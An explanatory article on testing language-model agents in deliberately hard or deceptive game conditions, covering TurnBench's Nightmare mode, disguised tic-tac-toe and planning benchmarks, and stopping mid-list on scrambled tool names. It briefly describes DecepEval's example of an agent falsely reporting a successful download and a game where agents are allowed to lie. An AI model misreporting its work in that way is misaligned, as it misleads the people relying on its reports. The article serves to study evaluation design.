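# Nightmare conditions: stress-testing language-model agents in deliberately hard or hostile games

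## What a nightmare condition is

A nightmare condition is a version of a game that a tester deliberately makes hard or hostile to see how well the player makes decisions. The players here are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tester has a model play both the ordinary game and the nightmare version, then compares the results. The name comes from the board game Turing Machine, which also provides a simple example.

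In Turing Machine, a player looks for a secret code of three digits, one blue, one yellow and one purple, each from 1 to 5. The player proposes a code and tests it with a verifier, a part of the game that checks a single rule (its criterion) and returns only "pass" or "fail". Suppose the player proposes blue 2, yellow 4, purple 3 and tests it with verifier A, whose card shows that it checks whether yellow is even or odd. The result is a pass. In the ordinary game, the player can conclude that the secret yellow digit is even. In the game's Nightmare mode, the pass may instead come from verifier C, which checks whether blue is smaller than purple. The proposal passes that check because 2 is smaller than 3, but the result gives no information about yellow. A player who still concludes that yellow is even will rule out every code with an odd yellow digit, possibly including the correct one.

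### Agents, conditions and games

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when it acts in several steps and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. The software around the model, called the harness, presents the game to the model, stores its notes and carries out its moves. In *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of test games, the prompt contained the current observation, the level, the remaining lives and steps, and the legal actions. Human players got the same information.

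A condition is one fixed version of the prompt, rules and environment under which a tester runs a set of games. The clean condition is the ordinary version, with true feedback and plain labels, and the tester measures the others against it. Some games are hard even in the clean condition, so a low score without this comparison doesn't show that a nightmare condition hurt the agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the range of difficulty in BALROG, a collection of six puzzles and games for testing agents. In BabyAI, the agent gets tasks such as walking to a blue ball and then picking up a grey key. Winning NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and people need years to master it, so an agent can die early there just because the game is hard.

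Testers like games because the rules determine who won. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, chose tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Nim (in which players take objects from piles) partly for this reason. In tic-tac-toe and Nim, a program can also compute the best moves in every position, so the researchers could count errors move by move without a second language model to grade the play. Against a perfect opponent, the small model GPT-5 nano found a best move in 88% of the tic-tac-toe positions where the choice mattered. Connect Four was too large for this method, so they used win rates and game length instead.

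Games are also repeatable. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of 37 tasks, generates each layout from a seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. It uses 25 official seeds for every task at each difficulty level, so two agents can face exactly the same layouts.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) question whether games are a good test of reasoning. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, they object that the strategy may already be in a model's training data, and that games mix reasoning with other abilities such as spatial understanding. They instead built environments around hidden rules, including some puzzles and games. Rada and Lisý addressed the concern about memorised strategy by disguising familiar games, which is itself a kind of disturbance.

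### What a tester can disturb

Four parts of a game are open to disturbance:

- The meaning of labels and rules. Rada and Lisý turned tic-tac-toe into a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins.
- The truth of feedback. In a puzzle by Yin and colleagues, the player looks for one heavy coin among 100, using a balance that gives the opposite of the true result once in every ten weighings.
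- The wording of the instructions. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test built on the board game Ludo, can add a paragraph telling the model to play aggressively and to value captures above the safety of its own pieces.
- The behaviour of other players. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), twenty agents can announce to their neighbours whom they are going to attack, and the prompt may tell them that they are allowed to lie.

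The number game in the first example is tic-tac-toe presented differently. The digits 1 to 9 can be arranged in a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so each winning line on the board corresponds to a winning set of numbers.

Hidden mappings and false feedback can look alike to a confused player, but they call for different play. A hidden mapping, such as the reshuffled verifiers in Nightmare mode, changes what a reply refers to. A player who works out a fixed mapping can then use every earlier reply. False feedback stays false however well the player understands the game, and the player can detect it only with further evidence.

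Wording is an unusual item on the list because changing it can leave the rules and the best move unchanged. *LUDOBENCH* measured its effect by showing models identical boards, once with neutral wording and once with wording that evoked a grudge. One of the six models changed its decision on 33% of the boards, another on none. These figures measure how easily wording sways a model, but not whether the model plays worse as a result, because a changed move isn't necessarily a worse one.

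Disturbing the other players makes the results harder to interpret. In *Werewolf* and *Avalon*, some players hold secret roles and talk their way out of suspicion. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) points out that the final outcome of such games alone may not reveal how good a decision was. A tester who moves from tic-tac-toe to *Werewolf* therefore loses some of the clear scoring that made games attractive as tests.

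### Difficulty, deception and hostility

The word "nightmare" covers three properties that a tester needs to distinguish. Difficulty means the player has more to work out, deception means the player receives false information, and hostility means someone works against the player.

*Agentick* raises difficulty without using deception or enemies. Depending on the task, its harder levels have larger grids, more objects or constraints, more randomness and longer play. GPT-5 mini succeeded in 49% of attempts at the easy level and 19% at the expert level, so testers should be slow to conclude from a steep drop that an agent was fooled.

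The coin puzzle contains deception without hostility, because the balance gives its false result on a random turn rather than one chosen to thwart the player. "Deception" here is broader than in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark that defines it as an agent's goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the situation. In a nightmare condition the model is usually the one being deceived, whereas *DecepEval* tests whether the model itself deceives, for instance by reporting a successful download after a tool has returned a message that the file does not exist.

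A board game between two good players is normally hostile but not deceptive. Rada and Lisý used an opponent that runs minimax, which searches the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome. Both sides see the whole board, and neither says anything false. In their Connect Four games, changing only the opponent reversed the results. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against an opponent that moved at random, and lost all ten against a program that judges moves by playing out random continuations. The number of games is small, but the results are so lopsided that the evidence is still strong.

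A neighbour in the attack game is both deceptive and hostile when it announces one target and strikes another. An agent can fail here for at least two reasons: it believed the announcement, or it recognised the lie but still had no good defence.

### Disclosed and undisclosed disturbance

A disturbance is disclosed if the tester has told the player that the game is disturbed in this way, and undisclosed otherwise. The same disturbance can test quite different things depending on whether it is disclosed.

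In the coin puzzle, the description given to the player states how often the balance is wrong. A player who knows this can weigh the same two groups of coins twice within one run of ten. If the results agree, both are true, since only one result in the ten can be false. If they disagree, a third weighing within the same ten shows which was false. A player who doesn't know about the fault has no reason to repeat a weighing, and a single false result can lead them to search among the wrong coins. Disclosing the fault makes the puzzle a test of whether the player can plan around it, whereas an uninformed player first has to notice that something is wrong.

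Disclosure also varies in degree. In *TurnBench-MS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game Turing Machine. In the prompt for Nightmare mode, they tell the player that the link between verifiers and displayed results is random, hidden and fixed for the entire game. They include an example of such a link but leave the player to find the actual ones. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* makes disclosure a setting that can be turned on or off. When it is on, the prompt informs the agents about deception. This makes it easy for an experimenter to change what the agents know without changing the rest of the game.

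A Board Game Arena bug report, *The solution given doesn't meet the verifiers*, shows what can happen when human players don't notice a disturbance. One Turing Machine player proposed blue 1, yellow 4, purple 5 and got a pass from the verifier whose card compared yellow with 3. The player concluded that yellow had to be greater than 3, but the site gave the solution as 412, with yellow at 1. Another player, tired of seeing the same "non-bugs", told people to check the game mode first. Nobody in the thread names the mode, and some of the complaints have other causes (one player had apparently worked out 534 and then entered 354), but a hidden mapping of verifiers to cards would produce this kind of contradiction.

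The display can add to the difficulty. In Board Game Arena's *Nightmare mode display of criterias*, a player objects that the screen makes the cards look already matched, because testing a letter means clicking the criterion card below it. A harness that prints each verifier next to a criterion could lead a language model to make the same mistake, even if the prompt has disclosed the mapping earlier.

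### Where the name comes from

Yoann Levet and Fabien Gridel designed the board game Turing Machine, which Le Scorpion Masqué published in 2022 and described as a "proto-computer" that works without electricity. To test a three-digit code, a player stacks three punched cardboard cards, one for each digit, over a verification card, and the single hole that remains open shows a tick or a cross. Each game has four to six verifiers, and exactly one code satisfies them all. The player may consult up to three verifiers in a round.

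The rulebook for the board game Turing Machine, in the Spanish edition by Tranjis Games, lists two harder modes for puzzles from the game's website. In Extreme mode, each verifier has two criterion cards, only one of which is valid. In Nightmare mode, the player does not know which verification card goes with which verifier. What's Eric Playing?'s review *#979* describes this as having a stack of each kind of card without being told how they match. Zatu's strategy guide *A Turing Machine Masterclass part five* ranks Nightmare mode as the most challenging way to play.

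Nightmare mode adds the work of matching verifiers to cards. Four verifiers can be matched to four cards in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and six to six in 720. In a puzzle that Zatu works through, the writer deduces before asking any questions that blue is 2 and that yellow and purple are 3 and 5 in some order. In the ordinary game, one question to the verifier that compares yellow with purple would settle the order. In Nightmare mode, the writer does not know which lettered verifier makes that comparison. The writer therefore proposes 235, a code that all the other verifiers are bound to pass, so that only the comparison could produce a fail. It takes four questions, all of which come back as passes, to confirm that 235 is right.

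All of those answers were true, as answers in this mode always are. "Misleading verifier" therefore describes Nightmare mode only loosely, because the verifier applies its criterion correctly and only its label misleads. In the terms above, the mode adds difficulty but no deception, and nobody works against the player beyond the usual race to finish first. Players still suspect the machine, and the rulebook has a box telling those who think it has made an error on one of the harder cards that they have probably fallen into the "X Paradox". Testers who hide false feedback in a game should expect some of this suspicion even when all the feedback is true, and should count the false alarms in that condition before concluding that an agent has noticed the false feedback.

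### Four questions, in order

The designer of a nightmare condition first has to decide what to disturb, because changing the labels, feedback, instructions or opponents tests different skills and causes different kinds of failure.

A game can still be won if some strategy reaches the goal within the limits, using only what the player can learn. If a balance is wrong once in ten weighings, the player can check its results. If it gave random results every time, checking would be useless, and a score of zero would not measure the player's ability.

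The best comparison for a result from a nightmare condition is a matched control, which differs from the nightmare condition in only one respect. For example, a model might see the same Ludo board with two different wordings.

A score alone rarely explains an agent's result. In Rada and Lisý's tests, GPT-OSS failed eight times to return a legal move in ordinary, undisguised tic-tac-toe. In a disguised game, a reader could easily mistake the same failure for confusion about the disguise.

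## How TurnBench's Nightmare mode works and what it found

In TurnBench, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on the ordinary game of Turing Machine, which they call Classic mode, and three of those models on the Nightmare version. All three did much worse in Nightmare mode. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the best Classic player, won about four in five Classic games but only one in nine Nightmare games. Five people who had never played before won nearly all their games in both modes.

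### An ordinary game, step by step

The three digits allow 125 codes. Each of the four to six verifiers has a card that lists two to nine criteria. Only one criterion on each card is active, and the player doesn't know which.

Each round has three steps:

1. The player proposes a code, which stays the same for the whole round.
2. The player queries up to three verifiers, one at a time, and sees PASS or FAIL after each query.
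3. The player either submits a final code or goes on to the next round.

The final code can differ from the proposed one. The player gets only one submission, which ends the game whether it is right or wrong.

In a Classic game that Zhang and colleagues work through, the secret code is 241 and the four cards are:

- Verifier 1: yellow is less than, equal to or greater than 4.
- Verifier 2: the code contains zero, one, two or three 3s.
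- Verifier 3: blue is less than, equal to or greater than yellow.
- Verifier 4: blue, yellow or purple is the smallest digit.

The player proposes 343. Verifier 1 returns PASS, so yellow is 4. Verifier 2 returns FAIL, so the secret code doesn't have exactly two 3s. Verifier 3 returns PASS, so blue is less than yellow.

In the second round the player proposes 345. Verifier 2 returns FAIL again, so the code doesn't contain exactly one 3. Three 3s are impossible because yellow is 4, so the code has none. Verifier 4 also returns FAIL. Blue is the smallest digit in 345, so it can't be the smallest in the code. Yellow is larger than blue, so purple must be the smallest. Blue is therefore 1 or 2 and larger than purple, so blue is 2 and purple is 1. After five queries, the player submits 241, which it had not proposed before.

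### What the hidden mapping changes

In Nightmare mode, the harness shuffles which card's criterion is checked under each label, so a player would learn far less from the first query in the example above. A PASS for 343 could mean that yellow is 4, that the code has two 3s, or that blue is less than yellow. Only the fourth card could not have produced it, because blue and purple tie at 3 and no digit is the smallest. Before any query, the four cards allow 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations of active criteria. The 24 possible mappings raise that to 2,592, although the rule that only one code can fit removes many combinations in either mode.

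A smaller game with only two verifiers shows how a player can recover a mapping. The active criterion on card 1 is "blue is greater than 3", the active criterion on card 2 is "yellow is even", and the harness has swapped the labels. The player sends 411 to Verifier 1 and gets FAIL. A naive player concludes that because a blue 4 failed, the secret blue digit can't be greater than 3, and rules out all 50 codes in which blue is 4 or 5, including the correct one.

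A more careful player changes only yellow and sends 421 to Verifier 1, which now returns PASS. Blue is still 4, so a verifier that checked only blue would have returned the same answer as before. Verifier 1 must therefore be checking yellow. Verifier 2 must then be checking blue, which the player has learned without querying Verifier 2. The player can also use the first FAIL again, because it now shows that an odd yellow digit fails.

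With more verifiers, the same test is less decisive. One TurnBench game has the cards about blue and yellow, plus one about which colour has the smallest digit and one about whether the code has more even or more odd digits. Changing 411 to 421 makes yellow even, but it also makes purple the smallest digit and gives the code more even digits than odd. Any of these changes could turn a FAIL into a PASS. Proposing 325 would help, because yellow is even in that code but purple isn't the smallest and most of the digits are odd. A PASS would then show that Verifier 1 checks yellow. Identifying this one label takes three rounds because the code can't change within a round, but the player can use the remaining queries in those rounds on other labels.

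A player can check a code without knowing which verifier belongs to which card, because a code that gets a PASS under every label satisfies every criterion, whatever the mapping. In the puzzle from Zatu's guide, the player confirmed the right code with four passes and never learned the mapping. A player may need part of the mapping to find a promising code, but Zhang and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they write that players must work out the mapping before they can begin to deduce the criteria.

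### What the prompt tells the player

TurnBench discloses the shuffle to the player. The prompt explains the hidden mapping at the start of the game and mentions it again when the player proposes a code and when the player first chooses a verifier. After the first and second queries in a round, a hint explains that a PASS refers to the criterion of the verifier secretly linked to the chosen label. Only the message after the third query omits this hint.

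The prompt also suggests changing the code carefully from round to round and watching how each verifier's answers change, as the careful player did in the two-verifier example. Since the models had both the warning and a workable method, the game tested whether they could act on them, and a lack of notice doesn't explain their failures.

Another line in the prompt is even more useful than the suggested strategy. It tells players to submit only after every verifier has returned PASS, or when their reasoning proves that the code meets all the criteria. The first condition works as well in Nightmare mode as in Classic mode, provided that all the passes are for the same code, though the prompt doesn't mention this.

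The prompt's wording may have made the game harder than intended. According to the prompt, each verifier shows results for a "different, hidden verifier", which literally means that no verifier can be linked to its own card. But the appendix describes a random shuffle in which the answer could come from any of the verifiers. A random shuffle of four, five or six items leaves at least one item in its original place about 63% of the time. If the harness used such a shuffle, a player who took the prompt literally would have ruled out the true mapping in most games. The human players read the same text and still won, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain the models' results.

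The layout may also mislead a model. At the start of the query step, the harness lists each numbered verifier with its own card's description, and the model has to keep disregarding this apparent pairing.

Finally, the prompt describes the game as a competition to win first place with as few rounds and queries as possible, but it also says more than once that accuracy matters more than speed. TurnBench's accuracy score counts only whether the final code is right, so a player who tries to save queries risks a wrong answer and can't gain a higher score by doing so.

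### How the models and the people did

Zhang and colleagues prepared 270 games for each mode, divided equally between easy, medium and hard. The models played all 270 Classic games but only 45 of the Nightmare games, 15 at each level. The human players played 45 games in each mode. The three models that played both modes were "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In the runs below, they also had to write out their reasoning before each choice (chain-of-thought prompting).

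| Player | Classic, 270 games | Classic, 45 games | Nightmare, 45 games | Turns per Nightmare win | Queries per Nightmare win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 81.5% | 84% | 11.1% | 21 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 76% | 17.8% | 16 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 53% | 6.7% | 12 | 6 |
| Five people, average | not tested | 96% | 94.2% | 38 | 17 |
| Best of the five | not tested | 100% | 100% | 40 | 20 |

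Gemini won 8 of its 45 Nightmare games, o4-mini-high won 5 and DeepSeek won 3. These numbers are too small to rank the three models, but all three did better than guessing. A random code would be right about once in 125 games, so guessing would win even three games in 45 less than 1% of the time.

The drop from Classic to Nightmare is far too large to be an accident of which games the models got, but it may not be due to the mapping alone. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the 45 Nightmare games used the same cards and criteria as any of the Classic games, so the underlying puzzles might have been harder. That could explain only a small part of the drop, because o4-mini-high won 61% of the hard games in the full Classic set and 13% of the easy games in Nightmare mode. Using the same 45 puzzles in both modes would control for puzzle difficulty.

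The other five models played only in Classic mode. This hardly matters for the three smallest, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, because they won at most about 2% of the 270 Classic games and had almost no room to drop. The omission of GPT-4.1 is more regrettable. It isn't a "thinking" model, but with chain-of-thought prompting it won 63% of the full Classic set, the same as DeepSeek. Without written reasoning, it won only 5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that "thinking" models may use their written reasoning partly as a memory for later steps. That memory is even more important in Nightmare mode, because the player has to compare answers from several rounds to recover the mapping.

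### Short games and early submissions

People took longer to win in Nightmare mode, averaging 38 turns and 17 queries per winning game, compared with 20 turns and 11 queries in Classic mode. (A turn here seems to be a single reply, such as a proposal or a query, so a round takes several.) The models' winning games changed much less in length. On the 45-game sets, o4-mini-high's went from 16 turns to 21, Gemini's from 13 to 16, and DeepSeek's from 14 to 12.

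Zhang and colleagues treat fewer turns and queries as a sign of stronger reasoning. That may be fair when comparing two players who win nearly every game, but in Nightmare mode the players with the shortest wins also lost most often. The averages cover only won games, of which DeepSeek had three. The number of queries in lost games would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give it.

A TurnBench game ends when the player submits a code, and the paper mentions no limit on the number of rounds, so a lost game should be one in which the player submitted a wrong code. Every answer in the game is true, so a wrong code must get a FAIL from at least one verifier. In each of the 40 Nightmare games it lost, o4-mini-high therefore submitted a code that had not passed every verifier, unless some games ended for unreported technical reasons. Checking a code against every verifier would have taken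 four to six queries over two rounds.

Every loss thus involved an early submission, but that may not have been the root cause. A model could have misread the labels and believed it had proved its answer, forgotten an earlier FAIL, or tried to save queries because of the prompt's request for few rounds. The last possibility is easy to test by removing that request and leaving everything else the same. The human players saw the request too, but they still made more than twice as many queries as the models in the games they won.

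### Errors that stayed in place

Zhang and colleagues also looked at what happens after a model makes a mistake, but only in Classic mode, using the reasoning that models wrote during play. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out each claim about which criterion was active on a card. A second copy compared the claim with the truth and labeled it correct, partial or incorrect. For example, if the active criterion is "yellow equals purple", then that exact claim is correct, "yellow is at least as large as purple" is partial because it still includes the truth, and "yellow is greater than purple" is incorrect.

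The authors checked 120 of these outputs by hand. The first step missed 13.7% of the models' conclusions, but almost everything it picked out was right. The second step put 99.4% of the claims in the right category. This check matters because Gemini was also one of the players.

Models usually didn't correct an incorrect claim about a verifier once they had made it. The error persisted in 53% of cases for o4-mini-high, 92% for Gemini and 93% for DeepSeek. Models lost most games with a persistent error. Gemini won 13% of them, compared with 95% of the games in which it made no errors or corrected the ones it made. For o4-mini-high, the figures were 32% and 88%. Puzzle difficulty probably explains some of this gap, since harder puzzles lead to both more errors and more losses.

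"Persistence" here includes cases in which the model never stated another conclusion about that verifier, and these make up most of the total. Of Gemini's 92%, about 72 percentage points were errors the model never returned to, and only 20 were errors it repeated at the next opportunity. For DeepSeek, the split was 86 and 7. A model would also count as persisting if it changed its conclusion without writing the change down, or if the first step missed its correction. The figures are therefore better evidence that models rarely revisited earlier conclusions than that they stuck to them.

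Zhang and colleagues also report that when models stated a new conclusion in the first round after an error, 65–70% of those conclusions were wrong again. For models that were still wrong several rounds later, the figure rose to nearly 100% by the fifth round. They interpret this as a loss of the ability to recover. Another explanation is that the easy errors get fixed early, leaving the hardest puzzles and the weakest players after five rounds. This would produce the same curve even if no model got worse at recovering during the game.

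The paper's examples show what the errors looked like. One model tested a verifier in the first round, got a FAIL and drew a conclusion from it, then wrote in the second round that it hadn't tested that verifier yet. Another queried three of four verifiers and decided what the fourth was checking from its own proposed code alone. A third tried to apply the rule that only one code can fit. It considered the correct combination of criteria for two cards, found that both 344 and 355 satisfied it, and rejected it because the answer wasn't unique. It overlooked that another card must check either that yellow equals 4 or that yellow is greater than 4. The first option leaves only 344, which was the answer. Zhang and colleagues don't count how often each type of error occurred.

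### Why the cause of the Nightmare failures is still unknown

A plausible explanation for the models' losses in Nightmare mode is that it encourages false early conclusions, which the models then don't revisit. The naive player in the two-verifier example makes this kind of mistake, and a model that never revisited it could win only by luck. But nobody has scored the models' reasoning in Nightmare mode, so there is no count of how often they took a label at face value, or how often they tried to work out the mapping and got it wrong.

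The harness has the true mapping for every game, so a tester could compare it with what the model wrote. A model that ignored the shuffle would write its conclusions just as it would in Classic mode, while one that tried to recover the mapping and lost track would contradict its own earlier notes. The final score is the same for both failures, though they call for different remedies.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lag far behind humans in complex reasoning over many steps. The results support this for the models they tested, at least in this game. The comparison with people needs some care because the human players may have had more practice. They saw the same text as the models and also had to record their reasoning, but their Nightmare average matches 212 wins in 225 games, the total if each of the five people played all 45. People get better at a game when they play it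 that many times. The models, as far as the paper describes, began each game with only the rules and the cards.

### Which figures to quote

The 100% human accuracy that the paper's abstract reports for both modes is the score of the single best player, as the table above shows. The average is 96% in Classic mode and 94.2% in Nightmare mode. Using the average instead of the best score hardly affects the comparison with the models, but the distinction matters to anyone who uses the 100% figure as a human baseline.

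The discrepancy for Gemini is larger. The main text gives its Nightmare accuracy as 13%, while the results table and the abstract give about 18%. The table is almost certainly right. It shows Gemini winning 2 of the 15 easy games, 4 of the medium and 2 of the hard, for a total of 8 of 45, or 17.8%. The 13% in the text matches Gemini's score on both the easy and the hard games, so someone may have copied it from the wrong column. The introduction also says the models scored "as low as 18%" in Nightmare mode, although 18% was the highest score and DeepSeek's 6.7% was the lowest.

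The best Classic score, achieved by o4-mini-high, differs between versions of the paper. The preprint by Zhang and colleagues gives 81.5%, based on all 270 games, while the published abstract gives 84%, based on the 45-game set. The same sentence of the abstract gives a Nightmare score of 18%, but that score is Gemini's, so a reader could easily mistake the two numbers for one model's fall. The fall for o4-mini-high was steeper, to 11.1%, while Gemini fell from 76% on the 45-game set to 18%.

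All these results come from models released in the first half of 2025 or earlier. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of Nightmare mode on 2026 models. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which introduces a newer game-based benchmark, mentions TurnBench only as earlier work on multi-turn tests. Current models are much stronger at long reasoning tasks, so the 17.8% shouldn't be quoted as what language models can reach today.

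## Hiding what names, actions and rules mean

TurnBench's Nightmare mode hides only which verifier is behind which label. A tester can hide much more of a game's meaning and still give only true feedback. The mildest option is to rename the pieces. A tester can also restate the whole game in another form, scramble the commands without explaining what each one now does, or withhold the rules and the goal. Only scrambled commands and missing rules force the player to experiment, because renaming the pieces or restating the game leaves the instructions complete.

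### The same game in other words

Rada and Lisý wanted to know whether models make mistakes in tic-tac-toe because they remember the game badly or because they reason badly about the position. They wrote four disguises:

- Hidden: the markers are B and W instead of X and O, and the prompt never names the game.
- Magic square: the number game from the first section, in which three numbers that add up to 15 win.
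- Add 5: the numbers run from 6 to 14, and the winning total is 30.
- River story: each player tries to cross a river of width 15 in three jumps, claiming jump lengths from 1 to 9 that nobody else can then use.

In the number game, each winning set is a line in this square:

```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

There are eight ways to pick three different digits from 1 to 9 that add up to 15, and each matches one of the eight lines on a tic-tac-toe board. Claiming 5 is the same as taking the centre. A player who holds 2, 4 and 6 has three corners and threatens to win with 5, 7 or 9. If two of those numbers are still free, the opponent can't block both. Adding 5 to every number adds 15 to any set of three, so the winning total becomes 30.

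Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The table shows how often each model found a best move in positions where the choice mattered, and how often a summary of its reasoning named tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Ordinary game | Magic square | Add 5 | River story | Named the game, add 5 | Named the game, river story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 84.4% | 42% | 48% |
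| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 90.1% | 77.9% | 83.5% | 54% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 70.3% | 26% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 94.9% | 100% | 98.6% | 72.1% | 63% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 58% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 41% | 76% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 100% | 93.7% | 95.9% | 28% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 44% | 71% |
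| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 98% |

Rada and Lisý conclude that the disguises leave performance largely unchanged. That fairly describes the strongest models, but in the river story, error rates rose about sevenfold for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and about fivefold for Qwen 3.5.

Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 92% of its magic-square summaries and only 26% of its add-5 summaries, yet it played equally well in both. This makes it unlikely that the drop came from relying on memorised positions and losing access to them when it no longer recognised the game, which would be the usual explanation. The river story may also have misled the model. Someone crossing a river makes jumps in order, so a player might think that the first three have to land exactly on the far bank, when any three claimed lengths can win. A tester could look for this misreading in the model's reasoning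 before attributing the drop to memorisation.

The recognition figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a game without naming it. They also cover whole sets of games. It would be more informative to compare the moves where a model named the game with those where it didn't, within the same disguise.

Some models played better when the game was disguised. GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 both made mistakes on the ordinary board but none in the magic-square version. Rada and Lisý attribute this to the magic square being a famous puzzle. Adding three numbers may also be easier for a language model than finding lines on a board written as text. In either case, a tester can't assume that disguising a game makes it harder.

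The disguise more consistently increased how much the models wrote. GPT-5.4 used about 800 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per move in the ordinary game and 3,600 in the river story, with no loss of quality. Under a tight limit on output, the same model might have scored worse because it ran out of room, and the tester might have wrongly concluded that it didn't understand the game.

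Scores in Nim changed even less. In the version Rada and Lisý used, players remove stones from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and whoever takes the last stone loses. The disguises turned the piles into light bulbs that players dim, characters who flee across a grid, or piles that players build up to a target size. In the building version, the number of stones still missing from a pile corresponds to the number left in a pile in ordinary Nim. The lowest score in any disguise was 91.7%, for GPT-OSS in the building version, compared with 98% in ordinary Nim.

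One likely reason is that Nim has a short rule for good play. In binary, the pile sizes here are 001, 011, 101 and 111. If every column contains an even number of 1s, as it does here, the player to move is losing. (The rule changes once no pile has more than one stone.) A model that knows this rule can apply it to bulbs or stones. GPT-5.4 named Nim in only 76% of its summaries for the building version but found a best move every time.

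### Mystery Blocksworld and its successors

The best-known disguise of this kind is the older Mystery Blocksworld, part of *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests for language models. It is a version of Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time, with the names of the actions and facts replaced by unrelated words. Suppose block b is on block c and the goal is to swap them. In Blocksworld, the player unstacks b from c, puts b down, picks up c and stacks it on b. In Mystery Blocksworld, the goal is that "object c craves object b", and the same plan is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b. The prompt explains what each action requires and changes, so the player has all the information needed to find the plan.

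GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems with these misleading words and 12 of 600 with random names. *PlanBench* treats this as evidence that GPT-4 succeeded in plain Blocksworld by pattern matching, since changing the names should not affect reasoning.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, later gave GPT-4 a full dictionary for translating the mystery words back into blocks. It still scored only 10%, compared with about 35% in plain Blocksworld. GPT-4 therefore had trouble using the translation as well as finding it, perhaps because it had to translate, plan and translate back without losing track.

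OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the mystery ones and 37.3% of those with random strings. The last two figures aren't directly comparable, because the random-string prompts also described the problems in a different format. Disguising problems lowered the model's score outside the blocks problems too. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview fell from 94% to 52% when the researchers disguised a set of delivery problems.

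A new vocabulary can also cause failures unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro returned no answers to the mystery prompts because its safety filter flagged them as possibly dangerous. Words like "attack" and "pain" may well have triggered it. Valmeekam and colleagues rightly left the model's mystery score blank instead of recording a zero. They also found that o1-preview wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable random-string problems impossible, though it never did this with plain names. A tester who counts refusals, claims of impossibility and wrong plans separately can see which of them the disguise increased.

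Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, disguised names more gradually. They took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens. The problems and their shortest solutions stayed the same. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 problems with plain names, then 25, 19, 15 and 16 as more names were replaced, and it never refused to answer. Forty problems are too few to separate neighbouring steps.

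Debnath and colleagues attribute the entire drop to the loss of meaningful vocabulary. Nothing else changed, so the vocabulary did cause the drop, but it could have done so in more than one way. Their checker rejects any plan with an action name that doesn't exist in the disguised problem, so a model that planned correctly but miscopied a meaningless token would fail just like one that never understood the puzzle. They report more malformed actions as well as more rule-breaking ones, so copying errors may account for part of the drop. Short, distinct nonsense words would be easier to copy and would hide the meaning equally well.

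Newer models lose much less performance when names are hidden. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new planning tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in *PlanBench*. They then replaced every name with a random string, which doesn't affect conventional planning programs because they ignore what names mean.

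| Model | Plain names, of 360 | Random strings, of 360 | Blocksworld only, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 → 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 → 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 → 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 → 31 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning consistently identified four of the eight kinds of task, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, but never identified the other four. Comparing the two groups gives a rough test of whether recognition kept its score up. The disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved from 104 to 97 in the kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Since the loss was seven tasks in each group, remembering the original puzzle can't be the main reason its score held up.

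Corrêa and colleagues found that the model wrote far more reasoning for disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. It may have failed some of the 14 lost tasks because it ran out of tokens.

### Scrambled commands

In the planning puzzles, the prompt still explains what "feast" does. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) removes that explanation too. Its agent works in a simulated computer system with 28 tools for jobs such as reading files and checking network connections. The agent gets five tasks in a row, such as finding a corrupted log file and submitting its ID, and can take up to 100 actions on each.

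At the start of these five tasks, the harness draws up a one-to-one mapping, in which every real name gets one code and no two names share a code. The mapping covers four things:

- function names, so that a command to read a file might become fn_3d8a
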